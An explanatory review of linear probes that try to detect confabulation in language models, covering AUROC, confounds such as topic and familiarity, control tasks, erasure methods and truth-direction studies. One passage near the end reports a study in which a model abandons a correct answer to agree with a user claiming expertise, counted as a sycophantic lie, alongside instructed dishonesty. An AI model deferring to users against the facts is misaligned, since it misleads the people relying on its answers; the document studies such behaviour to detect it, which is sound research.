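# What linear probes for confabulation detect: truth, familiarity, topic or fabrication

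## What a confabulation probe is and what it might be reading

A large language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a factual question, it nearly always produces the right kind of answer, such as a city when asked for a city, but sometimes nothing it stored in training supports that answer. A confabulation is a fluent, specific answer that a model produces without having retrieved a stored fact that supports it. Fabrication is the process of producing one.

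Researchers want to detect confabulations from the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. They usually use a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on those numbers. It often separates right answers from wrong ones well, but what it detects is disputed. The questions on which a model confabulates tend to differ from the others in several ways at once, such as rarer names, harder topics or different phrasing. These differences are confounds, because a probe can succeed by detecting them instead of confabulation.

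The terminology is unsettled. Researchers use "hallucination" more broadly than "confabulation", for false or unsupported output, and most probe studies apply it to any wrong answer. OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford, objects in its post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that the word now covers almost every kind of error, with no reason to expect that they all share one mechanism. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error.

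"Confabulation" also has no single definition. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) defines it as an answer that is fluent, confident and wrong. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that no rephrasing, change of instruction or sampling setting corrects. The Oxford group used it for arbitrary errors, and when University of Oxford (2024) announced the group's detection method, co-author Sebastian Farquhar warned that the method would miss mistakes a model makes consistently. All of these definitions require the answer to be wrong, whereas a definition based on how the answer was produced does not.

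### Building the probe

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, follow the standard recipe for their baseline. They took 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia, and had models from the open Qwen3 family answer them under the instruction "Answer briefly." A string comparison with the reference answer then labelled each reply right or wrong. For each reply they stored one hidden state, the vector of activations that a model holds at one layer and one token position. In a small model such as Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, that vector has 2,048 entries. The last step is to fit a logistic regression:

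p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each of its entries, b is an offset, and σ maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is high for the wrong answers in the training set and low for the right ones. The probe flags an answer when p passes a threshold. Researchers call w a direction in the space of hidden states because p depends only on how far h lies along it. They can also add this direction to the hidden states, or remove it, to see whether the output changes, which is called steering.

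The usual reason for using a linear probe, given in *Grounding Probes* (2026), is that it recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the target itself. Even a linear probe can overfit, though. Kazei worked with 784 questions and 2,048 entries per state, and when a probe has more weights than examples, some choice of weights will fit practically any labelling. This is why the probe is tested on held-out questions, and why Kazei also compressed each state to 16 numbers before fitting.

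The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here a wrong answer) scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The linear probe that Mrykhin and Malykh trained on Qwen3-8B reached 0.762 on TriviaQA, so it scores a random wrong answer above a random right one about 76% of the time. Plain accuracy is easier to inflate. Of 549 replies in Kazei's data that were either wrong answers or refusals, 402 were wrong answers, so labeling every reply a wrong answer gives 73% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

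A probe can get a good AUROC just by ranking questions by difficulty, because AUROC compares random pairs of right and wrong answers, and the two answers in a pair nearly always belong to different questions. A within-question AUROC avoids this by comparing only right and wrong answers to the same question.

### Before, during and after the answer

The confounds that can affect a probe depend on the position at which it takes its hidden state. Kazei takes it at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. At the final layer, a single linear step turns that state into the scores for the first answer token, so the state may well carry some information about the coming answer. But the model has read only the prompt at that point, and the probe can use anything about the question that predicts failure. Nearly every question in Kazei's set about events after the training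 cutoff names a year, and Qwen3-1.7B answered 19.5% of the post-cutoff questions correctly, against 47.3% of the earlier ones. A probe could therefore predict errors better than chance by responding to recent dates. To measure how well such cues predict errors, researchers use a question-only baseline, which predicts the model's errors from the question alone.

A probe applied at the end of the question also cannot separate right from wrong answers to the same question. If a model samples ten answers and gets four right, all ten share the same hidden state at that position, so the probe gives them the same score and its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

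Probes that run during the answer can escape that limit, and some errors begin at that stage. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco. A model that has written "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of" can no longer finish with Morocco, which is a kingdom, and completes the sentence with Niger. Mrykhin and Malykh point to work by Obeso and colleagues, who probe each named entity in an answer, and by Han and colleagues, who probe each claim. Probes at this stage may also read the type of token and its place in the sentence, since a personal name has a different hidden state from a "the" whether or not the answer is true.

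A probe applied after the answer can draw on the whole answer. Mrykhin and Malykh use the second-last token, while *Grounding Probes* averages the states over all the answer's tokens. Length, hedging and style can then all reveal the label, and this risk grows when the model did not write the answer. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, ran benchmark-supplied answers through three models and got AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000. The models had fabricated none of these answers, so the probe cannot have been detecting their own fabrication.

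### Two early claims

Researchers have doubted what such classifiers measure since the first ones were built. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer each trivia question 30 times, then trained them to predict the chance of a correct answer from the question's last token. They called this score P(IK), for "I know". Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen trivia. They acknowledged in a footnote that the model might have learned how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model gave higher scores to the questions it got right than to those the other got right, 0.463 against 0.408 for one model and 0.477 against 0.409 for the other. So the score held some information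 specific to the model, though not much.

Azaria and Mitchell made the bolder claim that a model's internal states reveal falsehood. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for another. On 245 sentences that the weaker model had generated, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the classifier was labeling any plausible sentence as true. A better threshold raised accuracy to between 65% and 71%.

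Both results come from models that are now several generations old, and neither team used a linear probe. Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model together with its classifier, while Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers. Later researchers kept their two interpretations, truth and self-knowledge, and added some that would make a probe's success less impressive.

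### What the score could mean

The first possibility is truth, in the sense of Azaria and Mitchell's sentences. A probe might respond to a statement's falsity regardless of who wrote it, just as the answer to "Is the atomic number of hydrogen 34?" doesn't depend on who asks. Correctness is narrower, because it concerns only whether the answer the model gave matches the facts. Asked "Who won the Best Actor Academy Award at the 1968 ceremony?", Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone other than Rod Steiger, who won. Correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, and the model may hold no record of it.

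Knowledge possession depends only on whether the model has stored the fact that the question asks for and can retrieve it. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model assigned a P(IK) of 18% to the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When they placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the score rose to 78%. P(IK) therefore tracked whether an answer was available, either from memory or in the prompt. Storage alone is hard to test from outside the model, so Kim and colleagues use a behavioural proxy, counting a fact as accessible if any equivalent phrasing, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer.

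Familiarity is how well the model recognises the name or question, whether or not it has stored the fact asked for. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) pairs questions about France with questions about a country that does not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Familiarity also varies by degree between these extremes. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in models adapted to Polish, the familiarity score rises gradually and answer correctness follows a similar pattern. Researchers use popularity as an external proxy for familiarity, estimating how often a name occurs in training text, usually from Wikipedia page views. Familiarity can be confounded with the form of a name, because invented names are also unusual strings of characters. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the number of tokens in an athlete's name alone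 distinguished known from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 under one tokenizer and 0.61 under another.

A probe might simply be reading a question's topic, which can be very effective. Qwen3-1.7B got none of Kazei's 26 sports questions right, and Kazei dropped the category. If the category had stayed in, a probe could have flagged "Who won the men's 100 metres at the 1932 Olympics?" just for being about sport, and it would have been right on every sports question.

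A question's format can similarly affect whether an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the request "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which random guessing satisfies about three times in four. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a probe on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice medicine) and tested it on the third. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57. They attribute the failure to differences in answer format and type of error. This is plausible, but the topic also changed, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

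A probe might also detect fabrication itself. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model with nothing stored about her may reply "Portland". A fabrication probe would respond whenever the model made up its answer, whatever the topic or name, even if Johnston really was born in Portland.

### Fabricated is not the same as false

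*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of a fabrication that is true. A model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have recalled the fact or guessed from the Swedish-sounding name, and the output is the same either way. The converse is a stored misconception, a false answer that the model retrieves rather than makes up, because its training text repeated the error often enough for the model to learn it.

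Crossing the three distinctions gives eight cases. The right-hand columns give the verdict of an ideal probe of each kind.

| Subject | Answer | Result | Example | Correctness probe | Possession probe | Familiarity probe | Fabrication probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Retrieved | Right | Capital of France | – | – | – | – |
| Familiar | Retrieved | Wrong | A popular myth about a famous person | Flag | Usually | – | – |
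| Familiar | Guessed | Right | Month in which Marie Curie's parents married, by luck | – | Usually | – | Flag |
| Familiar | Guessed | Wrong | The same question, wrong month | Flag | Usually | – | Flag |
| Unfamiliar | Retrieved | Right | Capital of Nauru, learned from a few mentions | – | – | Flag | – |
| Unfamiliar | Retrieved | Wrong | An error from the only web page about a village | Flag | Usually | Flag | – |
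| Unfamiliar | Guessed | Right | Lindgren's birthplace, from the sound of her name | – | Usually | Flag | Flag |
| Unfamiliar | Guessed | Wrong | Brenda Johnston's birthplace | Flag | Usually | Flag | Flag |

The word "usually" is there because a model can miss a fact under one phrasing and produce it under another. A probe that detects whether statements are true would agree with the correctness column, and would also flag false sentences that no model had generated. Topic and format have no column because the cases flagged by a probe that detects them depend on which topics or formats happened to go with which cases in its training questions.

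The columns agree for Paris and for Brenda Johnston. On a test set made up mostly of such questions, all four probes will have a high AUROC, so the scores won't show which probe is which. Only the cases in between can show that, and they are not rare. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as plain recall. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on heuristics such as the sound of a name, and that 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. These are estimates based on filters and page views, and a larger model would presumably guess less. Still, they suggest that we can't assume a model retrieved an answer from memory just because the answer is correct.

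One kind of error fits the table badly. Cheang and colleagues note that a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. The model has stored a real association between Obama and Chicago, but that association doesn't support the claim about his birth. The answer is a confabulation by the definition above, even though the model has plainly retrieved something. Cheang and colleagues call such errors associated hallucinations, because they depend strongly on what the model has stored about the subject, and they call errors like the Brenda Johnston one unassociated. A probe that detects fabrication only by the absence of recall would miss the Chicago answer.

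## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot prove

A high AUROC on held-out questions shows that some weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state correlates with the label, but not which property produces the correlation or whether the model uses that property when it answers.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can detect a property that the model doesn't need for its task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present using these networks' hidden states. With one architecture, it was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for networks trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained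 word vectors. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 61%.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, they deleted properties from the hidden states of BERT, a 2018 language model, and checked whether it still predicted words correctly. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Accuracy was this high because BERT could see the word, but when they hid it, the loss was still under one percentage point. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94% to 12%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so part of the drop came from how much was deleted. Across the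 six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's importance to the model, though six is a small sample.

A model could therefore carry a readable sign that it has nothing stored about Brenda Johnston and still answer "Portland" without using that sign. Only an intervention such as steering can test whether the sign affects the answer. Which property the probe reads is a separate problem, and neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain scans have worked on it for longer. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, take the example of predicting sex from a scan. Men's brains are about 15% larger on average, so a classifier can succeed by measuring size even if the researcher hoped to find local differences in structure. Whether size is a confound depends on the question, or as they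 put it, "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". A probe that reads the topic may be good enough for flagging risky answers, but anyone who claims to have found a mark of fabrication has to show that the probe isn't just reading the topic.

### A worked example with two topics

Suppose a test set has 100 questions on an easy topic and 100 on a hard one. The model answers 80 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones correctly. A probe detects only the topic, so it gives every hard question the same high score and every easy question the same low score.

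Pairing each of 100 wrong answers with each of 100 right ones gives 10,000 pairs. A pair counts for one point if the probe scores the wrong answer higher, half a point if the scores tie and nothing otherwise.

| Wrong answer from | Right answer from | Pairs | Points per pair | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard topic | Easy topic | 80 × 80 = 6,400 | 1 | 6,400 |
| Easy topic | Hard topic | 20 × 20 = 400 | 0 | 0 |
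| Hard topic | Hard topic | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | ½ | 800 |
| Easy topic | Easy topic | 20 × 80 = 1,600 | ½ | 800 |

The total is 8,000 points out of 10,000, so the AUROC is 0.80. Within either topic, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The probe cannot predict which of two questions on the same topic the model will get wrong, but its overall AUROC is still higher than the 0.762 that Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probe reached on real trivia.

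He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, who study medical images and photographs of faces, give the general formula. For a score that reads only which of two groups a case belongs to,

AUROC = ½ + β/2

where β is the share of wrong answers that come from the hard group minus the share of right answers that come from it. Here β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Real topics can differ enough for this to matter. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 34% of abstract algebra questions right on one common benchmark and 68% of anatomy questions. With equal numbers of each, the formula gives 0.67 for a score that reads only the subject.

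The overall AUROC can also rank probes in the wrong order. Suppose a second probe picks out the wrong answer in 75% of pairs, whichever topics the two answers come from. This probe detects something about the answers themselves, but its overall AUROC is 0.75, lower than the topic reader's, because 68% of the pairs mix the two topics and the topic reader does very well on those. The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides hallucinations into two kinds and points out that the overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each. Two models can therefore get different AUROCs just because they produce the two kinds in different proportions.

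### Control tasks and shuffled labels

One reason to distrust a probe is that it may have learned the labelling itself, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their probes labelled words with one of 45 parts of speech, using the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Random tags follow no grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

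A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the control scores show that the network could have done more of it by memorising. This is an argument for linear probes, although a control score of 71.2% means that the linear probe can also memorise a lot.

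High selectivity rules out memorisation as the main explanation for a score, but it does not prove that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, says it does. The topic reader is a counterexample. If every question appears only once, memorising random labels does not help a probe on held-out questions, so the control score is about 0.50. The topic reader then has a selectivity of 0.30, measured in AUROC, even though it encodes nothing about the model's answers.

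A better control shuffles the labels in a way that preserves the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. Early states in the chain succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. The real probes beat this second control by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they detected more than position. If labels were shuffled within each topic, the probe that detects only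 topic would score 0.80 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

Researchers have also criticised control tasks on other grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal way to solve a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on the random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the hidden states, which penalises memorisation without a separate control task. None of this work deals with confounds either, and a compactness measure would not expose a probe that detects topic, since topic is easy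 to encode compactly.

The simplest control in probe studies is to shuffle all the labels and train again. This rules out a score due to luck or to a fault in the procedure, such as test questions leaking into the training set. It doesn't show which property the probe detects, because a full shuffle breaks the link between the label and every property of the question, including topic and popularity. Even a probe that detects only topic would fall to an AUROC of 0.50. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used this control on a probe that predicts whether a model answers medical questions correctly. The AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.488, but this doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the probe detects correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states".

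To estimate how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the probe's, researchers repeat the shuffle many times. If b of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, *The Detectability Gap* uses (b + 1)/(B + 1) as the p-value, so 2,000 shuffles can't give a value below about 0.0005. Which labels researchers shuffle also matters. *PARALLAX* (2026) keeps the trained probe fixed and shuffles only the test labels, which gives a score of about 0.50 for any probe. Its comparison with a classifier that sees only the text is more useful.

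Repeated shuffles can still mislead if the researcher tried every layer and reported the best one. The best of 30 or 40 noisy scores will be well above 0.50 even when the probe has nothing to detect. In the medical study, the average over all layers with shuffled labels was 0.488, but the best layers averaged between 0.54 and 0.58. The researcher can correct for this by choosing the best layer afresh for each shuffle. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* did this 1,000 times for probes trained on 84 known and invented athletes. The threshold that the best layer's score exceeded in 5% of shuffles ranged from 0.721 to 0.742 across models. A single shuffle had given a threshold of only 0.62 to 0.64.

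The probes that separated known from invented athletes scored 0.99 or more, well above the higher bar. They still averaged at least 0.977 when the layer was chosen on one half of the athletes and the probes were tested on the other. But a probe that separated right from wrong answers about 42 known athletes scored only 0.584 on the smallest model, below the 0.677 from a single shuffle. With so few examples, chance can produce many AUROCs that look respectable. A probe that clears the bar has found a real pattern, but that pattern may still be the topic or the name.

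### Matching, regression and erasure

The remaining methods each address a known confound. The least drastic is stratification, which computes the AUROC only between cases with the same value of the confound, as with the 0.50 within each topic above. A within-question AUROC is the extreme case, with one question per stratum. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares a model's stated confidence with an estimate drawn from records of earlier attempts. The estimate's AUROC was 0.08 higher over all questions and 0.05 higher between questions with identical difficulty scores, so some but not all of its advantage came from tracking question difficulty.

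Stratifying changes only how the probe is tested. A probe trained on the full mix may have learned to rely on the topic because that was the easiest way to score well. If it then fails within each topic, the hidden states may still hold a better signal that a probe trained within topics would find.

Matching changes the training data as well. In the two-topic example, the researcher would keep 20 right and 20 wrong answers from each topic, so that topic no longer predicts the label, and discard the other 120 of the 200 questions. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of a model that predicts people's strength, with sex as the confound. Matching men and women on strength would discard much of the data on the strongest and weakest people, so the model would train on a narrower range of cases. Matching can also inflate a probe's accuracy. When Snoek and colleagues matched men and women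 on brain size after collecting the data, the classifier did better than it should have. Their simulations traced this to the matching, which tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify.

Popularity is harder to match than topic, because it varies continuously and Wikipedia page views measure it only roughly. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with signals of familiarity inside 22 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. Two people with the same page views can therefore differ in how familiar they are to a model, and a probe can use that difference.

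Regression keeps all the data. The researcher fits a straight line that predicts each entry of the hidden state from the confound, subtracts the prediction and trains the probe on what remains. With two topics, this amounts to subtracting each topic's average hidden state. Snoek and colleagues found that fitting the regression on the whole dataset before splitting it for training and testing made accuracy too low, in some cases significantly worse than guessing. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression inside each training split. Even then, regression removes only straight-line relations, so if topic changes the spread of the hidden states, that difference remains.

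Linear erasure has the same aim. An early algorithm, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe for the confound, deletes the direction it found, and repeats until no probe does better than guessing. It can delete hundreds of directions, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that it disturbs the model far more than newer methods. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit that removes every linear trace of a property. When the confound's value is known for each case, the result of that edit is the regression residual plus a constant.

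Some studies erase the direction of the label itself. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) removed the direction of the difference between the average hidden states of hallucinated and factual examples. This cut a probe's AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499, and they call the direction necessary. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes the same claim about correctness after a drop from 0.941 to 0.479 on one model. But this erasure makes the two averages equal, and He et al. point out that a fully fitted linear probe must then give every case in the fitting data the same score. The AUROC on that data is therefore guaranteed to be 0.5, and it should be close to 0.5 on new data. The same would happen if the two groups differed only in topic.

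Erasing a confound is more informative, but it can do harm when the confound correlates with the label. Suppose a probe detects a real property of the answers. Within each topic, it scores wrong answers higher than right ones by an average of d, and right answers have the same average score in both topics. Because 80% of the hard topic's answers are wrong and only 20% of the easy topic's are, the average score is 0.6d higher in the hard topic. Linear erasure of topic has to remove that difference, even though the probe wasn't detecting topic. If the gap within each topic stays at d, right answers in the easy topic will then score 0.6d higher on average than right answers in the hard one.

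Most pairs compare a wrong answer on the hard topic with a right answer on the easy one, and for these pairs the gap shrinks from d to 0.4d. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the probe starts with an AUROC of 0.80 both overall and within topics, the formulas of He and colleagues give an overall AUROC of about 0.70 after erasure, though the AUROC within each topic is still 0.80.

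He and colleagues prove that no choice of linear eraser avoids this. When the confound and the label correlate, and the confound is removed across the whole dataset, every linear score either has the same average for right and wrong answers or varies with the confound among answers with the same label. They propose removing only the trace of the confound within each label group, here among the right answers and among the wrong answers separately. The probe in the example would still score 0.80, and a probe on hidden states that held only the topic would score 0.50. On chest X-rays, where they tried to hide the presence of a chest tube without making a collapsed lung harder to diagnose, this method recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary erasure.

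### When the confound is a cause of knowledge

Topic is a fairly clean confound, because a question's subject, such as sport, is not part of what it means to know the answer. Familiarity is much harder to separate from knowledge, because both come from frequent mention in the training data. When a name appears in many documents, it becomes familiar to the model, and the model is also more likely to store the facts that those documents repeat about the person. The model presumably also has to recognise the name before it can retrieve those facts, and a retrieved fact usually produces a right answer.

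The evidence fits the first links of this chain. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects of their questions into three groups by Wikipedia page views. Llama-3-8B answered 5% correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a person or thing appears in text under any name from how often one particular name appears. It uses partial correlations, which measure how two quantities vary together after subtracting what a third predicts about each. On questions that used the standard name, accuracy still rose with total mentions after this adjustment, but it rose little or not at all with the frequency of the name itself. This suggests that accuracy depends more on how often the model has seen the subject than on how often it has seen that name, although correlations can't prove the causal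 order.

A researcher who ignores familiarity will overestimate what a probe detects. With equal numbers of questions from Cheang and colleagues' least and most popular groups, the two-group formula gives an AUROC of 0.79 for a score based only on the subject's group. That score would look like a decent confabulation detector, but it would rate Obama as safe and miss the Chicago answer. Associated errors like that one made up 1% of answers in the least popular group and 14% in the most popular.

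Controlling for familiarity creates the opposite problem, because it can also remove real differences in what the model knows. The model knows more about famous people than about obscure ones mostly because famous people are mentioned more often in its training data. Stratifying by popularity removes this difference in knowledge from the test, and regression or erasure may remove it from the hidden states. If recognising the name is a step in retrieval, erasing familiarity could even remove part of the process the probe is meant to detect. An imperfect probe for stored facts would then score lower even if it detects the right property.

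The uncontrolled AUROC measures how well the probe predicts errors over the mix of questions in the test. The AUROC at equal popularity measures how well the probe separates facts the model has learned from facts it hasn't when the subjects are equally prominent, which is closer to the evidence needed to support a claim about fabrication. A large drop from the first to the second shows that the probe's success depended on differences correlated with popularity, but it can't show how much of that was familiarity and how much was the model having learned more about popular subjects.

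Using finer strata doesn't remove the problem. Among equally famous people, a birthplace appears in far more documents than the month in which someone's parents married, so the model is both more familiar with questions about birthplaces and more likely to have stored the answers. Matching facts by frequency would hold constant what caused the model to learn them. To separate familiarity from stored knowledge, a test needs cases where the two differ, such as an obscure person whose birthplace the model has stored.

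## Probes trained on written true and false statements

A researcher who writes the test sentences can remove several confounds. "The city of Surat is in India" and "The city of Surat is in Peru" share a topic, a template and a name, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting a hard topic or an obscure city. But the model is processing sentences that somebody else wrote, so a probe that flags the false sentence may or may not flag an answer that the model made up itself.

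### A direction that carries over between topics

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a collection of true and false statements that researchers still use. They chose simple, uncontroversial statements that their models, from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, were very likely to understand. One dataset covered which country a city is in, another covered what Spanish words mean, and a third compared numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." Others negated these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

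Marks and Tegmark first looked for the hidden states that affect a model's verdict on a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a run in which the city was Toronto. The states that affected the verdict were at the city's name, at the end of the sentence (its last word and full stop), and at the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on the states at the end of the sentence.

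Besides logistic regression, they tried a simpler way to choose the probe's direction, which is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

In the larger models this worked about as well as logistic regression. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, every type of probe trained on number comparisons was more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words. The two datasets have no topic and almost no wording in common, so topic and format can't explain that result. Probes on the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters, generalized less well. Its hidden states for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the sentence contained the word "eighty".

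True sentences are usually more probable than false ones, so a probe might succeed by detecting probability instead of truth. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it was 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish words. Negation reverses the relationship, and the correlations for the negated datasets were −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

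Marks and Tegmark used this reversal to check whether likelihood could explain their results. They trained probes on 10,000 pieces of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These likelihood probes did well on the Spanish words but worse than guessing on some other datasets, especially those where true statements were less probable than false ones. Likelihood therefore can't explain a probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements. Other explanations remain possible because, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, statements this uncontroversial can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

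They also added the direction to the hidden states of false statements to test whether the model would label them "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of averages from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85, while the logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33. Surprisingly, a difference of averages from the likelihood data scored 0.70, although it classified truth poorly. They suspected this was because they ran the test on the Spanish words, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. The model was judging a statement in its prompt, which is a different task from answering a question.

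### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on statements containing the word "not". A classifier that detects truth should give opposite labels to a statement and its negation.

Marks and Tegmark suggest how such a failure can arise. Suppose the hidden states encode both truth (t) and how closely the two terms, such as Paris and France, are associated (c). A probe weights t by α and c by β.

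| Statement | t | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | α + β |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −α − β |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −α + β |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | α − β |

If the training set has only affirmative statements, truth and association always agree, so the probe can rely on either. When β is larger than α, the probe will misclassify every negated statement. Adding negated statements to the training set makes association useless as a predictor, so the probe has to rely on truth.

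To answer the objection, they trained probes on both affirmative and negated city statements, which improved accuracy on other datasets, mostly on the negated Spanish statements. Using a larger model also helped. True and false "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) credits Bürger and colleagues (2024) with a related answer, a two-dimensional subspace for truth that accounts for earlier failures on negation.

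The objection therefore holds against probes trained only on affirmative statements, but it doesn't show that models lack a truth direction. It also applies beyond the word "not", because any property that matches truth throughout the training set can replace association in the table.

### One truth direction or several

Ying and colleagues tested how well a truth direction generalizes across different kinds of statements, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or as descriptions of ethical conduct. A probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four.

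These probes scored AUROCs of about 0.55 on two further datasets. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and suggested an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then supplied true and false statements and counted the true ones as lies because they broke the instruction. This reversed the labels, so a probe that detected literal truth would have scored close to 0 on this second dataset. A score near 0.5 means that the probes reliably detected neither literal truth nor obedience to the instruction.

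A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on one dataset fail on another, and that narrower directions exist alongside it. To isolate the narrower directions, they removed the general ones and trained a probe on each domain separately. These probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on the others.

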